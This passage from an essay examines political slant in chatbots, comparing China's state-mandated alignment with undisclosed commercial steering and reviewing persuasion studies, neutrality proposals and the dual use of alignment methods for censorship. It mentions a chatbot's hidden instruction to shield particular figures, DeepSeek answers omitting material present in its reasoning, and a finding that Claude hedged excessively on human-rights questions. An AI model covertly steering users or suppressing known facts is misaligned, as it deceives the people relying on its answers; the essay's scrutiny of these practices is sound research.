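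None of these experiments tested a government's account of events in a country where newspapers and schools repeat it. They also measured changes of opinion, so they can't capture the main harm of an omission, which is that it keeps people ignorant without changing their minds. For example, someone might never learn that soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in 1989.

### Can people allow for a slant they know about?

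People often miss a slant, and noticing it may not protect them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of an older OpenAI model. Many used it like a search engine, starting with questions such as "What is covenant marriage?" Of those given a slanted version, 54 per cent noticed the slant, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing.

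Warning people in advance may work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some of the 3,208 participants first read a short notice that language models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the models' persuasive effect by about half. Some participants also learned which side the model would argue, but this gave them no significant extra protection.

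Warnings don't always help, though. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, most did not notice the bias, and a warning before or after the task made no difference. Part of the influence came from people adopting biased suggestions in their own writing, which may be harder to resist than someone else's argument.

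People can also discount answers that they should believe. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT discussed an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with each of 2,144 Americans. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive, even though it was defending the view of most academic economists. Such a warning can make people more sceptical without helping them tell which claims are wrong.

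### Is a declared slant better than a hidden one?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that open state alignment is at least honest. China publishes the rules its chatbots must follow, so anyone can find out that an answer about Taiwan will probably match the government's position and then look for another account, as a reader of a Party newspaper might. Someone who uses a model with an undisclosed slant has no particular reason to look for one.

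But a declared aim doesn't reveal what an answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compares DeepSeek's answers with the reasoning it writes beforehand. DeepSeek replied to most politically sensitive prompts, but its reasoning often included material on subjects such as civic rights and public mobilisation that was missing from the answer. Even a user who knew China's rules thoroughly could not have worked out the missing material from them.

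Users may not see the declaration either. According to Colville and colleagues, the licences of many Chinese open models don't require a company to disclose which model its product is built on. A person in Germany could therefore read an official Chinese account in a European company's chatbot without knowing that Chinese rules had shaped it.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence over another person's decisions. Unlike someone who is threatened, a manipulated person doesn't know about the pressure and takes the resulting decision for their own. On this view, a company that secretly steers its users wrongs them even if hardly anyone changes their mind, as in the basic income experiment. Users also can't object to steering they don't know about, which is why the FTC's proposal treats disclosure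 as a defence.

This argument applies best to deliberate steering, such as a hidden instruction to ignore sources critical of the company's owner. It applies less well to many other slants. For example, GPT-4o's summaries of the 1919 strike may have influenced readers without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A company that fails to check for such effects may be careless, but it isn't manipulating anyone.

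Hidden steering can also become known, as Grok's instruction about Elon Musk and Donald Trump did. Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where outsiders can find it. In the basic income experiment, users of the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid steering, though a weak one if the slant is subtle.

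The usual comparison between China's rules and opaque Western models combines the question of whether the slant is disclosed with the separate question of whether users can lawfully use a different tool.

| | Users can choose another tool | The law leaves the public no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Declared slant | A chatbot openly sold as conservative | China's published limits on public chatbots |
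| Hidden slant | Grok's unannounced instruction about Musk and Trump | Secret official orders to Chinese platforms |

A slant is easier to defend if it is declared and if users can avoid it. Open state alignment and undisclosed commercial steering are difficult to rank because users can't avoid the first and aren't told about the second. Parts of China's system are secret, so it has both faults to some degree.

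### Why coercion matters

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against silencing opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). If the silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error, and if it is false, they lose the clearer understanding they would gain from seeing why. Often it is partly true and supplies something the accepted view lacks. Mill concluded that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility", because nobody can safely ban an opinion as false without being certain that it is.

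Under China's rules, any company that offers the public an accurate account of June 1989 risks punishment. If an American company's model refuses to discuss a subject or heavily slants its answers, the company can't stop competitors from offering a model that answers differently.

Private companies aren't exempt from Mill's argument, because he also feared that society could suppress unpopular views without any law. If a few companies supplied most people's answers and avoided the same subjects, users could stop encountering an opinion even though nobody had banned it.

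Competition also protects users much less from a bias in the text that every company trains on than from one company's own bias. Suppose someone asks three American chatbots in Chinese whether China is a democracy, and all three give a version of the official account. Their answers seem to confirm one another, even though all three models may have learned the account from copies of one government script. Waight and colleagues found that all nine newer models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese, which suggests that this problem is real.

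That weakens the case for commercial models without making them equivalent to state-aligned ones. A developer outside China is free to add other sources, correct the slant and advertise the correction, which a developer of a public chatbot in China is not allowed to do.

### May a political community set its own limits?

Defenders of state alignment can reply that every society restricts some speech. Germany makes Holocaust denial a crime, and the European Union bans Russian state outlets. Few people would want a handful of companies in California to decide what the world's chatbots may say. Colville and colleagues quote Singapore's digital minister, who said Western models trained mainly on English text may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours. A country could reasonably want models that know its languages, history and customs.

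The Chinese government frames this as a matter of sovereignty in its Global AI Governance Initiative. According to Colville and colleagues, the related Global Security Initiative leaves each country free to "pursue its own security" and treats foreign criticism of its human rights record as interference. At its strongest, the argument is that people in one society have no authority to impose their values on another, especially given the history of colonial rule.

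This argument supports a community's right to decide without foreign control, but it doesn't show that a government may decide for the community. Chinese citizens also disagree with one another about politics. If Americans shouldn't settle political questions for China because the two countries disagree, Chinese officials have no obvious right to settle them for their citizens.

Majority support for the limits, which a government could cite in their defence, is weak evidence of consent if the limits also hide the facts that people would need to judge them. A German can campaign to repeal the law on Holocaust denial, challenge it in court and read the historical evidence behind it, but a Chinese citizen who wants the ban on discussing June 1989 lifted can't freely explain what the ban conceals. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused most requests for help organising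 people around political issues in China.

The sovereignty argument also counts against some of China's AI exports. When the Chinese model Kimi answered a question about Australia's view of the world with praise for the Communist Party's leadership, it gave Australians a political message that their institutions had not chosen. Anyone who defends sovereignty consistently should object to that, just as they would object to an American chatbot that enforced American political taboos in China.

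Companies, too, need to justify their authority to steer what a chatbot says. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that using AI to exercise power requires justifying what the power is for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. A company that steers a chatbot towards a good cause might be able to justify its purpose. It would still need to explain why it may do so in secret, and why the choice belongs to its executives and not to its users or their elected representatives.

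### What does human rights law require?

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, protects the right to hold opinions without interference. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information "regardless of frontiers". States may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

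The treaty therefore allows some limits. A ban on inciting violence can meet these conditions, and a court order against a defamatory answer may too. China's ban on harming the nation's image is much harder to justify, because the treaty doesn't list a country's image among the permitted reasons. The government might appeal to national security, but it would have to show that suppressing an accurate account of 1989 was necessary to protect it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, says in guidance cited by the Oversight Board that laws penalising criticism of the authorities are incompatible with the treaty.

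However, China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the full obligations don't apply to it. China is also formally committed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but isn't a treaty. The moral claim that every government should respect this freedom is stronger than the legal claim that Article 19 binds them all.

The law is weaker still for companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, but they are not a treaty. Under the principles, when a government's demands conflict with those rights, a company should look for ways to honour the rights as far as it can. The Oversight Board reads the principles as also covering harm from products that other businesses build on a company's model. It wants developers to help those businesses understand when government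 pressure has affected an answer.

By these arguments, enforced state alignment is the more serious wrong for people who live under it, because it restricts a whole society's access to information and people's ability to challenge that restriction. For an individual user elsewhere, undisclosed commercial steering can be worse. A researcher in Paris who knows DeepSeek is state-aligned and compares its answer with others may be less likely to be misled than one who trusts a chatbot with a hidden political instruction. The content also matters, since denying a massacre is worse than describing a tax policy too favorably, whoever is responsible.

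### Is a neutral model possible?

The comparison would be easier if companies could simply build neutral models. According to *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), they can't. The paper defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives several reasons why no model can achieve it:

- Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject.
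- The middle of the political spectrum is also a political position.
- Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify a developer's intentions or predict an answer's political consequences.
- People with their own biases write the training text and rate the answers, and a model's partly random output can be slanted on one occasion even if it is balanced on average.

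The paper adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways for developers to approximate it.

| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining the question | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without a direct answer | It can confuse the user or hint at a view |
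| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The bias can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Treating users and comparable topics alike | Answers are less personal |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's own bias | It can reinforce that bias |
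| One system | System transparency | Publishing the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different slants | Users need to know the slants and compare them |

To help users compare models, the paper proposes a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's slant on several dimensions and the likely sources of that slant. Separate labels would cover different countries and languages.

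In a test on American questions, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99 per cent of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 per cent. Claude gave several viewpoints on 69 per cent of questions about universal human rights. The researchers wanted direct answers to those questions and counted this as excessive caution, so even their idea of approximate neutrality includes a commitment to human rights.

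One objection is that neutrality is impossible only under some definitions. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind may be achievable, in which rules don't assume that any one idea of the good life is superior. For example, a developer could justify giving both sides of an abortion debate equal help by saying that citizens deserve equal respect. Equal respect is itself a value, but people who disagree about abortion can share it.

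Approximating neutrality also requires a coherent idea of what neutrality is. People can tell which of two imperfect lines is straighter because they understand what a straight line would be. If the ideal of neutrality contradicts itself, as some of the paper's arguments suggest, they can't judge which of two models is more neutral in the same way. It makes more sense to treat the eight techniques as separate aims that sometimes conflict. For instance, a model can't both treat all users alike and match each user's bias, so a developer has to say which aim it has chosen.

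Some of the techniques could also help a censor. A model that refused every question about June 1989 would count as using refusal to approximate neutrality, even though its silence would serve the government that wants the subject forgotten. The paper recognises that refusals can favour one side and keep people from knowing their rights. Neutrality through diversity has a similar weakness. Its formal definition requires the variance of the models' answers (how much they differ) to exceed a threshold. A new model that denied the massacre would raise the variance without making anyone better informed.

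Answers that acknowledge the killings and give a range of death tolls are closer to the evidence than answers that deny them, even if neither kind is free of politics. So the claim that every model is biased can become an excuse when a government uses it to argue that its chatbot is no worse than an American one.

### Can the same methods serve a censor?

Researchers developed most alignment methods to make models helpful and prevent harm. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that these methods can serve any purpose. A company that can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb can use the same method to make it refuse questions about a massacre. Better methods for making refusals hard to bypass will strengthen both kinds of refusal. They compare this with nuclear physics, which led to both power stations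 and weapons.

Since every form of alignment changes or suppresses some answers, they need a way to identify misuse. They propose two criteria, either of which is enough:

1. The use violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information.
2. The use serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor challenge them.

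The first criterion covers the suppression of accurate accounts of June 1989. The second would cover a hidden instruction that protects a company's owner from criticism. The criteria are useful because they apply whether a state or a company is responsible.

The two criteria leave difficult cases, though. A company that limits election answers to avoid bad publicity serves its own interests, but it may also protect voters from errors. A company that openly slants its model might fall outside the second criterion, because users could see the decision and leave. Neither criterion is much help in judging a slant that nobody intended, since Ball and Hackemann are concerned with deliberate misuse.

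Ball and Hackemann recommend three kinds of remedy. Independent auditors should get access to companies' alignment policies, methods and data, and researchers should build tests of censorship and bias that cover political systems worldwide. Governments and the industry should preserve competition so that users can choose between models. Schools and researchers should make people more aware of manipulation, for example by discussing the risks of alignment research in scientific papers.

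Each remedy is incomplete. Disclosure rules do little when the state that would enforce them is doing the censoring, which is why the authors also want tests that work without a developer's cooperation. Competition does little about shared training data, and the authors observe that Chinese censorship affects Western models through the text they are trained on. The experiments on warnings give some support to public education, but people also need to know when to trust an answer.

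Ball and Hackemann consider a libertarian argument that alignment research should stop because adults can decide what to read and nobody expects a word processor to check documents for dangerous ideas. On this view, tricks for bypassing a model's restrictions protect freedom, as do VPNs, which get around internet blocks. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because poorly aligned models can help criminals or harm vulnerable users, and because the danger grows as AI systems act more independently.

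Post-training can replace a visible refusal with a fluent official account, as newer versions of Qwen appear to do. A ban or a keyword filter can't do that. Others might call the risk exaggerated, since governments censored the internet long before language models existed and can still ban foreign chatbots, and since courts and constitutional rights limit what officials in democracies can demand. This is a fair point about crude censorship, which needs no advanced research, but it doesn't account for this use of post-training.

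The best reply to Ball and Hackemann is that the same methods help people who oppose censorship. Perplexity relied on them to retrain DeepSeek-R1, and Frank relied on them to recover withheld facts. If researchers stopped publishing their work, a government with its own engineers could still train models to censor, but independent auditors would have fewer ways to find out what those models left out.
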